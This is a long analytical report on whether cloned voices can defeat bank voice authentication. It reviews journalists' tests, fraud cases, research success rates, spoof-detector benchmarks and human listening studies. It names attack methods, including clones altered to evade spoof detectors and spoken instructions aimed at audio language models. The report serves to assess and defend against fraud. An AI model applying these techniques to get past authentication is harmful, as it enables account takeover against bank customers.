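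Amanda Hoover of Business Insider went further in 2025 than the earlier testers. According to AlterNet's *'A tactic scammers are increasingly adopting'*, she used a clone of her voice to speak to an employee of her own bank. She obtained her balance after giving her debit card number and the last four digits of her Social Security number, then tried and failed to change the account's PIN and email address. Hoover couldn't tell whether the bank had noticed the synthetic voice.

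Hoover's test may have little to do with voices. The summary doesn't mention speaker verification, and a stranger who read out the same digits in their own voice might have learned the balance too. But Hoover at least tried to do something with the account after getting in, and the bank's other controls stopped her. When she asked several large US banks how they detect such fraud, some didn't answer, Citi declined to give details, and JPMorgan Chase said it was investing in "cutting-edge solutions".

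No journalist appears to have published a comparable test in 2026, so the newest public test of a named bank is two years old. Cloning software has improved since then, and banks have had time to change their systems.

### What one success proves

If a cloned voice gets past a bank's check even once, that refutes a claim like HSBC's that criminals "can't replicate your voice", and shows that a voice match and a date of birth should not be enough to give access to an account. But one success doesn't show how often clones get through, and the published tests can't be combined into a rate.

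The reporters' tests can't establish a success rate, partly because the reporters seldom counted their failures. The twin succeeded once in eight attempts, Cox failed an unstated number of times, and Guardian Australia gave no number. Editors also choose which tests to publish. If ten reporters tried ten banks and three got in, the seven failures would make much weaker stories, and readers would see only the three successes. Rates have to come from researchers, who can make thousands of attempts and report all of them.

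The testers also had advantages that most criminals lack, so the tests may exaggerate the danger from a stranger. They knew their own account details and dates of birth, could provide good samples of their own voices, and in Vahl's case held the registered phone. HID Global, a security company cited by Biometric Update, recommends combining voice with information such as the caller's location. Biometric Update notes that this might catch many frauds but would not catch one by the account's owner. A bank that weighs several signals might accept a slightly doubtful voice because the rest of the call looks normal, but refuse the same clone from an unfamiliar phone.

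In other ways the tests may understate the risk. A reporter tries one or two accounts and stops after getting in, while a criminal gang can try many customers' accounts, needs only a few attempts to work, and has more reason to persist. The tests also provide very little evidence about theft. Of these testers, only Hoover tried to change anything on the account, and none tried to send money to someone else. The banks' main defence, that a payment requires more than a voice, remains almost untested in public.

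### Have criminals done the same?

*Voice deepfakes are coming for your bank balance* (Flitter and Cowley, 2023), a New York Times report, gives the best account of early criminal attempts. In it, Nuance, whose software many banks used, disclosed that an attacker with a synthetic voice had breached one of its financial clients in October 2022, after more than a dozen attempts. Brett Beranek, who ran Nuance's security and biometrics business, said this was the only successful breach of a Nuance customer and that real attacks were still extremely rare.

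Nuance's admission is credible because the company had good reason to keep quiet about a failure of its own product. Its claim that there was only one such failure is less certain, since it covers only what Nuance and its clients had noticed. The report doesn't name the institution or say what the attacker could do once inside, or whether any money left the account. Lloyds said four months later that it had seen no such fraud, but it was speaking only about its own customers, so its statement doesn't contradict Nuance's.

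Vijay Balasubramaniyan, the chief executive of Pindrop, also told Flitter and Cowley that his company had reviewed more than five billion calls to financial call centres over a decade. Each centre typically received between 1,000 and 10,000 calls a year from fraudsters. Only "a handful" of these fraudulent calls used a computer-generated voice, and the first had come within the past year. Most of the computer-generated ones went to credit card call centres, where employees answer. In a recording from March 2023, a robotic voice complained about a declined card and repeated the complaint when the employee asked for a name. The employee transferred the call and flagged it as possible fraud.

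Clive Kabatznik, an investor in Florida, is the only named customer in this evidence. In the spring of 2023 he called his representative at Bank of America to discuss a large transfer. She then got another call, apparently from him, asking her to move money elsewhere. The voice repeated itself, talked over her and used garbled phrases, and she hung up. Two more calls followed in quick succession, and she reported them to the bank's security team.

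It was an attempt at account takeover, but it involved no voice check. The fraudster had to fool a banker who knew Kabatznik, and failed. The evidence that the voice was synthetic is also second-hand, because Kabatznik told the reporters what the banker had told him, and Bank of America would not make her available or discuss the case.

The attempt worried the banker so much that she stopped answering his calls and emails, including the real ones. They took about ten days to get back in touch, and in the end he visited her office. A bank that becomes suspicious of a customer's voice needs another quick way to identify them, or it will lock out the real customer.

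Official evidence is only slightly stronger than these reports. The FBI (2024) warned in December of that year that criminals gain access to bank accounts by impersonating people with AI-generated audio. It gave this one line in a long list of uses for generative AI, and didn't identify a case, give a number or say whether the audio fooled software or staff. The warning suggests that investigators had seen or heard of such cases, but it isn't evidence of how many there were.

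A complaint considered by Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, seems to conflict with Santander's statement. A Santander customer, whom the service calls Mr B, said the bank had told him that an unknown person had passed its voice recognition check and so gained access to his account. He believed this gave the fraudster the last thing they needed to begin the fraud.

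Mr B's account doesn't mention a clone. A recording, a mimic, an ordinary false acceptance or a mistake at enrolment could all have the same result. The account is also his version of what the bank said. But if he reported it correctly, Santander knew of an impostor who had passed Voice ID, and its statement to the BBC has to be read narrowly. The bank might attribute a fraud like this to stolen personal details, even though the criminal also had to pass the voice check. Voice ID could then let a criminal in without the bank recording it as the cause of any fraud.

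Some people in the security industry describe a far bigger problem. In *How a new wave of deepfake-driven cyber crime targets businesses*, Tummalapenta writes that deepfake calls are overwhelming the call centres of major banks, but he gives no count to support this. He is a chief technology officer in IBM's security services business, which sells help with such attacks.

Goldstein and Sattar (2026), in *The voice fraud threat to banking*, are more restrained, although they also work for a company that sells fraud detection. They say that synthetic-voice attacks on financial institutions rose about twentyfold in 2024, and that systems flagged roughly one banking call in 750 as potentially fraudulent over the same period, counting suspected fraud of every kind. Their opening example is the Arup fraud, which involved no bank's voice check. They also write that many institutions still see deepfake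 voice fraud as an emerging threat rather than a fully operational one. An article like this would be an obvious place to cite a well-documented case of someone using a cloned voice to get past Voice ID and steal from a bank customer, if there were one.

### Why is the record so thin?

Criminals may have easier ways to get into accounts than cloning a customer's voice. The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (November 2025) reports more than 5,100 complaints of account takeover since January 2025, with losses above $262 million, or about $51,000 per complaint. It describes criminals who pose as the bank, trick customers into revealing information, and use it to get into their accounts. This doesn't require them to imitate a particular person's voice.

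Attackers can also get past bank security by taking over a customer's phone number. Dolor (2025), in *Brothers-in-Law Steal $794,000 From Elderly Victims After Porting Phone Numbers*, describes a federal indictment of two Californians in which no one is accused of imitating a voice. Prosecutors allege that in May 2023 one of them took over several accounts belonging to two elderly people, partly by transferring a victim's phone number, which let him defeat the banks' two-factor authentication.

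Security questions still fail too. In another complaint to the ombudsman, Santander accepted that someone had compromised Mrs K's account but denied making a mistake, because the caller knew enough about her and the account to pass security. After a fraudster changed a Halifax customer's phone number, the customer argued that voice recognition would probably have prevented it. He may well have been right, because a fraudster needs a separate clone for each customer but can use one list of stolen personal details against thousands.

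Voice ID also covers a minority of customers. HSBC's active users in 2019 were 11% of its UK customers, and a caller who fails its voice check can answer security questions instead. A criminal who already knows the answers gains little from a clone. Nuance made a similar argument on its website, saying that fraudsters rarely use deepfakes because they take so many resources, and that identity theft and other routine methods account for most phone fraud. The claim about resources is outdated, since journalists with no special training have made deepfakes cheaply, but the claim about routine methods is harder to dismiss.

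Another possibility is that clones get through unnoticed. When a clone passes, the bank records a successful match. If money later disappears and the customer denies making the call, the bank has that record as evidence that they did. In 2017, Sassone asked how a customer could prove that a mimic or software had made the call, especially if the bank insisted that its system was perfect. If the caller only listens to a balance and hangs up, the customer may not notice anything to complain about.

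The attacks that come to light may therefore be the clumsy ones. Nuance's client suffered more than a dozen attempts before one worked, and the Bank of America employee heard garbled speech in three calls. A clone that sounded natural and passed on the first attempt would be much harder to notice. A bank's statement that it has not seen any fraud is stronger evidence if the bank has checked disputed calls for synthetic speech than if it is waiting for customers to mention it. Neither Lloyds nor Santander said whether it had made such checks.

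Banks also have little to gain from telling the public. Chase, TD Bank and Wells Fargo didn't answer when Vice asked whether criminals had used synthetic voices against their customers. Nuance disclosed a breach but didn't name the victim. Biometric Update's *6 US banks buttonholed on voice biometrics* reports that Sherrod Brown, who chaired the US Senate's banking committee, wrote to JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley, Charles Schwab and TD Bank after the Vice and Wall Street Journal tests. In July 2023 the Senate Banking Committee (2023) published a letter from Brown and three other senators, who said the banks' replies showed no "uniform and robust approach" to AI-driven threats. The letter gives no count of attacks.

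Banks can keep a few cases quiet more easily than a large number. Customers who lose money complain, and the ombudsman publishes its decisions even if the bank would prefer it not to. If clones were being used to empty many accounts through Voice ID, there should be many disputes like Mr B's, in which customers deny making calls that the bank's software matched to their voices. For theft, then, the main reason for so few recorded cases is probably that criminals have easier methods. This argument is much weaker for callers who only want information, because their victims may never know that anyone called.

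## What have researchers found when they tested voice authentication?

Every voice authentication system in the main published studies accepted some cloned voices. Reported success rates range from 0% to 100%, depending on the system, the cloning program and how the researchers count success. Some researchers report the share of clones that a system accepted, while others report the share of people for whom it accepted at least one clone within a certain number of attempts. If an attacker tried ten clones of each customer's voice and the system accepted exactly one of each ten, the success rate would be 10% by the first measure and 100% by the second.

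### Azure, WeChat and Alexa in 2021

*Hello, It's Me* (Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues, 2021) was one of the first large tests of voice clones made with neural networks. The researchers tested the clones against an open-source program and three commercial systems: Microsoft Azure's speaker verification service, the voice login of the Chinese messaging and payment app WeChat, and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa.

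The researchers enrolled 90 speakers in Azure, using public collections of recordings, and tried ten clones of each. With the better of two cloning programs, Azure accepted 30% of the clones in one collection of native English speakers and 22% in another. It accepted 9% in a third collection, mostly of people with other first languages. They also report that at least one of the ten clones worked for 62.5% of the speakers. That percentage fits the 40 people in the two native-speaker collections (25 of 40) but can't be a share of all 90, so it probably overstates the risk for the whole group.

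Fourteen volunteers used clones of their voices to attack their own WeChat and Alexa accounts, which both link a voice to a personal account. Nine got into WeChat with at least one of six clones, although on average only 1.3 of the six worked. All six worked for one volunteer. Alexa accepted 62% of the commands in a cloned voice, including some that opened private email and calendars. But in a few trials it also gave access to a different person speaking normally, so the Alexa result may reflect a lax check more than a good clone.

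The same team tried an older cloning program that had fooled an early speaker verification system more than 90% of the time. Azure accepted at most 11% of the cloning program's output, and the open-source verification program accepted none. Verification had improved enough to reject most of the old clones, so success rates more than a year or two old may not hold for current systems.

Wenger and colleagues considered their figures conservative because they used only free programs trained on public data. They also wanted a larger and more varied group of speakers. They informed Microsoft, WeChat and Amazon, but their paper includes no replies from them.

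They then played pairs of clips to 200 US residents in an online survey and asked whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other a clone, half recognised the mismatch for strangers' voices and 80% for the voices of Donald Trump and Michelle Obama. In another test, 14 computer science students who were not expecting a trick joined a video call with cameras off, in which one of the two interviewers spoke only through a clone of their own voice. All 14 answered that interviewer's questions, opened a web page when asked and gave their student ID numbers. Ten had been told beforehand that the interviewer was ill, and only the other four later said the voice had seemed off.

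A student ID is not very sensitive, and the students trusted their own department. Still, call-centre employees are in much the same position as those students. They hear bad lines and hoarse customers all day, and would rarely have a reason to listen as carefully as the survey participants did.

### Where the 99% comes from

*Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2023), a study from the University of Waterloo in Canada, tested an arrangement that a careful bank might use. The caller has to repeat a random phrase, and separate programs check the words, the voice and whether the speech is live. The researchers tested five speaker verification systems with 14 spoof detectors from published research. One of the five was Amazon Connect Voice ID, a commercial product for call centres.

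Ordinary clones had only an estimated 0% to 22% chance of passing all the checks within six attempts, depending on the combination of checks. After the researchers altered the clones to remove traces that spoof detectors rely on, the six-attempt estimates rose to between about 10% for the strongest combination and 99% for the weakest.

These are calculated figures. Kassis and Hengartner measured how many of 474 altered clones passed both the voice check and the detector, then reduced the result by 14% to allow for the phrase check, which they had tried on only 25 clones. If p is the resulting chance of success in one attempt, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

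P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the weakest combination p works out at about 57%, which gives 99% after six attempts. For the strongest it is under 2%.

The University of Waterloo's press release, *How secure are voice authentication systems really?*, gave the 99% success rate in its opening lines. Further down, it gave much lower rates for Amazon Connect of 10% in a single four-second attack and over 40% in less than thirty seconds. The 99% isn't directly comparable with the 10%, because it covers six attempts on less sophisticated systems rather than one attempt on Amazon's. A fair comparison would be 57% on those systems against 10% on Amazon's for one attempt, or 99% against over 40% for about six.

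Even the 10% figure probably makes the product Amazon was selling look more secure than it was. On its own, Voice ID accepted 69% of the ordinary clones and 65% of the altered ones. The release doesn't describe the set-up behind its lower figures, but they closely match the paper's results for Voice ID combined with one of the research detectors, which were 27% after three attempts and 46% after six. Amazon added its own spoof detector after the researchers reported their findings, and the researchers left testing it to future work.

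Most of these results assume that the caller uses an app, which transmits clean sound. A telephone line removes some of the detail, which affects both attackers and defenders. Six of the 14 detectors became too inaccurate on phone audio for the researchers to include them. The best of the remaining eight accepted 6% of the altered clones by phone, compared with 12% through an app. The other seven accepted between 22% and 57% by phone. These percentages are for the detector alone, so fewer clones would pass a full set of checks.

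Kassis and Hengartner also considered what happens if a customer disputes a transaction and someone at the bank plays back the call. Twenty people compared an altered clone with a real recording of the same person, and judged the speakers to be different only half the time. When both recordings were genuine, they still judged the speakers to be different for 18% of pairs. An employee's opinion of a recording is therefore weak evidence for either the bank or the customer.

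### Newer systems, including a bank's app

The survey of threats by Kamel and colleagues, updated to March 2026, covers 86 studies. They conclude that clones are a more practical threat than subtle distortions designed to confuse a particular model, because the distortions often fail when played through a loudspeaker. The success rates in the survey can't be ranked against each other, because they come from studies with different speakers, systems and measures, and the researchers did not repeat the tests under the same conditions.

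In *From One Stolen Utterance*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of the newer tests and the only one that includes a working bank service. The team, from Zhejiang University in China, made about 470,000 voice clones of 7,200 people, each from a single short recording, and tried the clones on eight systems.

The most successful clones fooled three open-source voice authentication programs 86% to 97% of the time. A commercial service from iFLYTEK, a Chinese speech technology company with more than 200 customers in finance, accepted up to 81% of clones. For 98% of the 469 people tested on the service, at least one clone was accepted within ten attempts.

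The researchers tested the app of a national bank, which they do not name. The app lets customers authorise payments and cash withdrawals by reading out a random series of digits. Eighteen volunteers enrolled, and the researchers played clones of their voices to the app. It accepted 45% of the clones from the more successful of two programs, and within three attempts it accepted at least one clone for 69% of the volunteers. (The paper's introduction gives 45% as the share of victims, but its results table shows it is the share of clones.) The researchers also completed a transfer and a withdrawal from a cash machine.

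This is stronger evidence than a journalist's single success, but it doesn't mean that a stranger could have emptied 69% of the accounts, because the bank also uses other authentication factors, which Wang and colleagues did not try to defeat. They made their clones from clean recordings, and all the volunteers were students in their twenties and thirties. Because only 18 people took part, the true figure could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower. The test used an app, so it doesn't show how the same check would perform over a phone line.

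In 2021, Azure accepted clones of women's voices far more often than clones of men's, 47% against 8% in one dataset. Wang and colleagues later tested clones of 7,047 speakers on other systems but found no significant difference between the sexes. Clones of older people were a few percentage points less successful.

A smaller study shows that even a strict threshold may not help much. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers, using 20 minutes of speech from each. Two of the authors work at WeBank, a Chinese online bank. The researchers set their speaker verification system to accept only one stranger in 10,000, the limit NIST sets for other biometrics. It accepted between 43% and 83% of the clones, depending on the program that made them. The clones' average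 similarity scores were 0.56 to 0.68, close to or within the usual range of 0.6 to 0.8 for two recordings of the same person, so a higher threshold would have turned away real customers.

Hong and colleagues tested an open research model that they trained on public recordings, not WeBank's own service, although they write of "commercial" speaker verification. Their study is evidence about the general method, but much weaker evidence of how often a clone would pass at any particular bank.

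Developers are also trying to use an audio language model, a program that takes in sound and answers questions about it in words, to check both who is speaking and whether the speech is real. Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues (2026), in *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification*, found that such models did little better than guessing until they were trained for the task. Training made them competitive, though conventional combinations of separate programs still led in some respects. Kamel and colleagues warn that these models may have their own weakness, since a caller could try to influence them with spoken instructions.

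### What a limit on attempts does

Limiting the number of attempts is useful when a system's other checks stop most clones, but nearly worthless when they accept most of them. In Kassis and Hengartner's estimates, allowing three attempts instead of six cuts the risk from about 10% to 5% for the strongest combination of checks, but only from 99% to 92% for the weakest.

Their formula treats attempts as independent, which they justify by the wide variety of clones an attacker could produce. As a rough check, the table uses tests on real systems to compare the share of people for whom at least one clone worked with the share the formula predicts from the average success rate of a single clone. The 2021 rows come from Wenger and colleagues, and the 2025 rows come from Wang and colleagues, who used two cloning programs, here called A and B.

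| System | People | Clones accepted | Clones tried per person | Predicted share of people | Observed share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, 2021 | 40 | 26% | 10 | 95% | 62.5% |
| WeChat, 2021 | 14 | 22% | 6 | 78% | 64% |
| WeChat, 2025, program A | 18 | 30% | 10 | 97% | 57% |
| WeChat, 2025, program B | 18 | 24% | 10 | 94% | 81% |
| Bank app, 2025, program A | 18 | 45% | 3 | 84% | 69% |
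| Bank app, 2025, program B | 18 | 31% | 3 | 68% | 67% |

The observed share is below the prediction in every row, though only negligibly in the last, probably because some people's voices are easier to clone than others'. An attacker who fails several times has probably picked someone whose clone scores badly, and more attempts with similar clones won't help much. The 99% figure is therefore better read as an upper estimate for the weakest systems.

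The same pattern limits what a bank gains from refusing a fourth or fifth attempt, because the customers most at risk are those whose clones pass on the first. On the open-source programs, clones made from written text succeeded on the first attempt for at least 75% of people. A limit on each account also doesn't stop someone from trying many accounts once each.

Companies don't always set such limits strictly. In 2021 WeChat allowed six voice logins a day before it required a password, according to Wenger and colleagues. Wang and colleagues found that it allowed more than ten. The bank's app was stricter, but clones from program A passed the voice check for more of its users within three attempts than for WeChat's users within ten.

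### Has anyone tested what banks use today?

Journalists have tested named banks, but none of these controlled studies has. The Zhejiang test comes closest, though the bank may have changed its app since then. The bank acknowledged the weakness and, after several meetings, asked the researchers to delay publication by six months. Amazon and Alibaba, whose smart speakers the team had also fooled, acknowledged the problem too, and Alibaba worked with the team on countermeasures. The researchers also informed WeChat but do not mention a reply.

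Amazon has discontinued Voice ID, the call-centre product in the Waterloo study. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2025 and recommended that customers move to Pindrop. AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* gives 20 May 2026 as the end of support and access. The Waterloo attack may have had little to do with the decision. In Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025), the fraud consultant Simon Marchand blames a lack of investment and expertise.

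A more important gap is that none of the studies above tested Gatekeeper, Nuance's voice security product for call centres. Microsoft held 80% to 90% of the market when it acquired Nuance in 2022, according to CX Today's *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating*. The only evidence of how often a clone passes Gatekeeper comes from Nuance's own figures and a few stories of individual calls.

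Outside researchers now have difficulty filling such gaps. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026), a paper on impersonation attacks, reports that by early 2025 the major providers had restricted or banned academic tests of their online speaker verification services. The researchers asked for permission, did not get it, and used public models instead. They expect their results to apply to commercial systems because companies build those in similar ways. Commercial systems may share the basic weakness, but attacks on them may succeed at different rates. In the Zhejiang study, WeChat and the bank's app accepted far fewer clones than the open-source programs did. Wang and colleagues could test the two apps because volunteers used their own accounts. This method is slow, which helps explain why the bank result comes from 18 people.

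Some vendors have their software certified by a laboratory instead. Biometric Update reports that the laboratory iBeta tested software from Veridas, another voice biometrics company, against an international standard for resisting spoofs. The software passed, which required blocking every attack in the test. But this was a level 1 test, the most basic grade, and passing it doesn't show how the software would perform against the best current clones on a bank's phone line.

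## Can software or people tell a cloned voice from a real one?

Software is much better than people at telling a cloned voice from a real one. On public test recordings, the best spoof detectors now make fewer than one error in a hundred, while people misjudge nearly a third of the clips they hear. A bank's calls are harder to judge than test recordings because they come over phone lines and very few of them involve a clone. When clones are that rare, most of the calls a detector flags will be from genuine customers, even if the detector is very accurate.

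### How a spoof detector works

To build a spoof detector, a developer collects recordings of real people and of synthetic speech, labels each clip, and trains a neural network to separate the two groups. In the detectors that Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025), a Microsoft team, describe in *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, the network gives each clip two numbers. If a measures how strongly the clip resembles the synthetic group and b how strongly it resembles the real one, the score is

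s = (a − b) / 2

The detector flags the clip if s is above a threshold, which involves the same kind of trade-off between errors as in speaker verification.

A network trained to tell real clips from fake ones will use any difference between them, even one unrelated to synthesis. If the real clips in a collection begin with a short silence and the fakes don't, the network can score well by looking for silence. Delgado and colleagues think such shortcuts explain why detectors scored almost perfectly on many research collections but were of little use elsewhere.

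The simplest way to combine a spoof detector with speaker verification is to accept a caller only if they pass both checks. A developer can also merge the two scores into one, or train a single network to do both jobs.

### The ASVspoof challenges

Researchers have compared detectors since 2015 in public competitions called ASVspoof. Entrants train their detectors on labelled clips, then score a test set made with other cloning programs. In the 2021 edition, the best equal error rate on a task based on phone and internet calls was 1.32%, according to *ASVspoof 2021* (2021). On a second task, about fakes posted online, entrants did well in the trial phase and notably worse in the final. The organisers thought entrants had fitted their detectors too closely to the trial clips.

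The next edition, ASVspoof 5, was still the latest in June 2026, when *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) used it as a test. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a much harder contest than the earlier ones. Those used about 100 speakers recorded in an echo-free room, while the new clips came from a collection recorded by more than 4,000 people on their own equipment. The 32 types of attack were divided without overlap into eight for training, eight for development and 16 for testing. The people who made the test fakes had also adjusted them against sample detectors. The detection test had 138,688 real clips and 542,086 fakes.

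The best equal error rate was 8.61% for entrants who used only the supplied training data, and 2.59% for those who could add other data and start from large models already trained on real speech. Two standard detectors that had done well in earlier editions had rates of 29% and 36%. In a later paper on the results, also called *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) report that detectors did worse on deliberately disguised fakes and on audio compressed by neural networks.

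A separate track tested detectors combined with speaker verification. The organisers scored each system by a cost, in which each term is an error rate:

cost = 1.58 × (customers refused) + 0.16 × (strangers accepted) + 0.84 × (spoofs accepted)

These weights assume that 5% of attempts are spoofs and that letting an impostor in costs ten times as much as refusing a customer. The best system had a cost of 0.08. Speaker verification combined with a detector that guessed at random had a cost of 0.69, and replacing that detector with one of the two standard ones only reduced the cost to 0.68. A bank that adds an outdated detector to its voice check may therefore gain almost nothing.

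Error rates on this test set have since fallen sharply. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, report an equal error rate of 0.14% for their company's detector, which made 521 errors on the 680,774 clips. But an average over many types of attack can hide high error rates on some of them. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an overall rate of 3.60% for its own detector, with rates from 0.48% to 7.74% depending on the attack.

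A detector with a low equal error rate can still miss many fakes at the setting a bank would choose, which flags few real voices. On most of the ASVspoof 5 test set, the Microsoft team's preferred detector had an equal error rate of 3.8%. When set to flag only 1% of real clips, it missed 34% of the fakes.

### New generators and real recordings

Developers often say that a detector works on "unseen" speech, but the word can mean several things. *CoReLoop* (2026), a paper on detector design, points out that a clip may be new to a detector even if the program that made it is not. In one of the paper's own test collections, all five cloning programs also appear in the training data. A new program may also be closely related to familiar ones. The hardest case for a bank is a clone made by an entirely new method and sent over a kind of line that is also new to the detector.

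*Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 open-source and three commercial detectors on 14 collections of speech. All but one of the open-source detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019. One of these, Nes2NetX, had an equal error rate of 0.12% on the ASVspoof 2019 test clips, 22% on ASVspoof 5 and 39% on a collection of fakes made with newer methods. Guessing would give 50%. The best commercial detector, from the French company Whispeak, averaged 3% over the 14 collections but had a rate of 12% on the hardest.

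Much of the difference comes from training data. Selvarajan and colleagues cite a comparison of two versions of one detector, tested on the same recent fakes. The version trained on similar material had an equal error rate of 3.5%, compared with 23.8% for the version trained on ASVspoof 2019. Detectors therefore need regular retraining as cloning programs change, and Kamel and colleagues describe existing ones as "largely reactive".

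Fakes found in public are even harder to detect, because they contain music and noise and have been compressed several times. Selvarajan and colleagues summarise two tests on such fakes. On audio that circulated in 2024, the best of eight commercial detectors was right 89% of the time. On social-media fakes in 14 languages, eleven academic detectors had equal error rates of 40% to 50%, which is close to guessing. Selvarajan and colleagues say their own detector's error rate on the social-media collection is less than half the lowest previously published.

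Commercial detectors have improved quickly since these tests. In September 2025, Dowerah and colleagues reported equal error rates on ASVspoof 5 of 9.9% for Whispeak and 16.3% for Resemble AI, which sells both cloning and detection. By November 2026, newer versions had rates of 0.71% and 0.45%, according to the Arena's leaderboard as quoted by Selvarajan and colleagues. Modulate, which led the leaderboard in August, averaged 1.1% over all 14 collections, according to its own *Deepfake Detection* (2026).

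Some of that progress may be specific to the tests. The collections are public, and developers can train on the parts set aside for training. *Teffic-Audio* (2026), which describes another detector scored on the Arena, acknowledges training on those parts of some collections. The rules allow this, but it makes a high rank weaker evidence of how the detector would handle unfamiliar fakes.

### Over a telephone line

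An ordinary narrowband phone call carries only frequencies between roughly 300 and 3,400 hertz, so any trace of synthesis outside that range never reaches the bank. Compression then alters the remaining sound, which helps explain why several detectors in the Waterloo study failed on phone audio.

Delgado and colleagues ran the most realistic published test of detecting synthetic speech on calls. They asked 80 people to role-play honest and fraudulent call-centre calls modelled on telephone banking. Those playing fraudsters chose their own speech software, and everyone improvised around a script. The calls produced 2,263 segments, about half of them synthetic. The researchers used none of the segments to train the detectors.

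When set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine segments, the team's preferred detector caught 88% of the synthetic speech in one call set-up and 76% in another. The 1% is a rough estimate because the test included only 1,143 genuine segments, about 11 of which were flagged. Detectors trained only on the usual research collections did much worse, and adding fakes that had passed through real phone calls to the training data improved detection greatly. A small model trained on the fullest mixture of data did better than models about 90 times its size trained on the research collections alone.

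Newer detectors seem to handle phone compression far better. In the tests by Selvarajan and colleagues, the equal error rate on ASVspoof 5 was 0.05% for uncompressed clips and 0.10% to 0.29% for clips with narrowband phone compression. But the clips were recordings of people reading aloud, with compression added afterwards, not conversations in which a caller interrupts, turns away from the phone or walks down a street. Dowerah and colleagues found that adding simulated room echo to ASVspoof 5 clips increased the error rates of three open-source detectors by about half. It's hard to say how much of the gap between the Microsoft results and the newer ones comes from better detectors and how much from easier recordings.

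### Vendors' claims

Vendors of detection software typically report accuracy of around 99%, but their figures can't be compared because each vendor chooses its own test clips and threshold, according to Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*. Podonos, a company that evaluates voice software, set up a common test in May 2026 with 4,524 short English clips, half of them real and half made by about 25 cloning and text-to-speech programs. Podonos doesn't disclose which clips are real, and it scores each detector at its normal setting.

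By 29 October the test covered 16 commercial vendors. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) reproduce the full results in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. Two detectors from their company, Neural Defend, came first with three errors each, and 13 of the 28 systems were right at least 95% of the time. Resemble AI's best detector flagged 0.7% of real clips as fake and missed 0.4% of fakes. Pindrop's flagged 6.2% and missed 3.7%. Two well-known vendors did badly. Hive missed 30.5% of the fakes, and Reality Defender flagged 53.7% of the real clips it accepted.

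These vendors' claims have had some independent testing, but less than one might assume from the leaderboard. Podonos ran only three of the commercial systems itself. The other vendors processed the clips on their own computers and sent Podonos their answers to mark. The clips have stayed the same since May, and in that time the leader's errors have fallen from 88 to three. Vendors can also see their results before deciding whether to publish them. The real clips come from three public collections that speech researchers have used for years, so a detector might partly be recognising those collections. Podonos has also done paid work in the same small industry, including an evaluation for Resemble AI.

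Another leaderboard, DFBench's *The Speech Deepfake Detection Benchmark 2025* (2025), also uses test clips that developers have not seen. Its top system, again from Resemble AI, correctly identified 98.9% of the fake clips but only 94.4% of the real ones, so it mistook more than one in twenty real clips for fakes.

The test's main gap for banks is telephone audio. Podonos has prepared versions of its clips with the compression used on landline, mobile and internet calls, but had published no results for them by November. Pindrop sells to call centres, so it may do better on those clips than on the current ones. The 16 vendors do not include Microsoft, whose subsidiary Nuance has supplied many banks.

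### Can people hear the difference?

The largest listening experiment is an online game run by Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*. Its 1,768 players made 35,532 judgments on single clips, about half of them real and the rest from 138 speech generators. They judged 29% of the fakes to be real and 36% of the real voices to be fake. Fakes from commercial services were the most convincing, with 39% judged real. A detector that ran alongside the game was right 94.5% of the time. (Müller also works for Resemble AI.)

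In a 2021 version of the game, 472 players judged 27% of fakes to be real and 27% of real voices to be fake. Müller and Choong conclude that people have since become more suspicious of real speech rather than worse at spotting fakes. This is plausible, but the clips also changed. The 2021 fakes came from ASVspoof 2019, a collection based on very clean recordings, while the newer real clips included rougher audio of public figures. If the 2021 real clips were as clean as the fakes, poor sound in the newer clips may explain some of the extra suspicion.

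Practice helped a little. Players saw the correct answer after each round, and they were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15. They stopped improving after about 20. The gain may be exaggerated, because most players left early and those who stayed may have been better from the start. Native English speakers had no significant advantage, but people who called themselves computer experts did about four percentage points better than everyone else. Müller and Choong also cite an earlier study in English and Mandarin, in which listeners were right 73% of the time and training made very little difference.

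A much smaller experiment had worse results. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark any parts of a recording they thought were synthetic. The participants detected fully synthetic speech less often than chance would predict. Labels about where a recording came from had no overall effect on accuracy. Yet the participants rated the quality of synthetic and real speech differently, so they had noticed a difference without concluding that the voice was fake.

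Listeners might be better at telling a cloned voice from a real one when they know the speaker, as they were with famous voices in the survey by Wenger and colleagues. The 2026 game didn't test this. Familiarity may help a private banker who speaks to the same few clients every week, but call-centre employees usually talk to strangers.

People would probably do worse on calls at work than in these experiments, because the players knew that fakes were common and could replay each clip. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of synthetic voices in phone scams, notes that most listening tests use short clips without context.

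### How often would an alarm be right?

In the earlier illustrative case, 100 of 1,000,000 calls come from clones. A detector that catches 95% of the clones and wrongly flags 1% of genuine callers would raise 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones.

In general, if c is the share of calls that use a clone, d the share of clones that the detector catches and f the share of genuine callers that it flags, the share of alarms that are right is

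cd / [cd + (1 − c)f]

Because so few calls are cloned (c), the share of alarms that are right depends far more on how often the detector flags genuine callers (f) than on how many clones it catches (d). Catching all 100 clones instead of 95 would barely change that share. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector could flag no more than about one genuine caller in 10,500. The Podonos test has only 2,262 real clips, too few to show whether any detector meets that limit.

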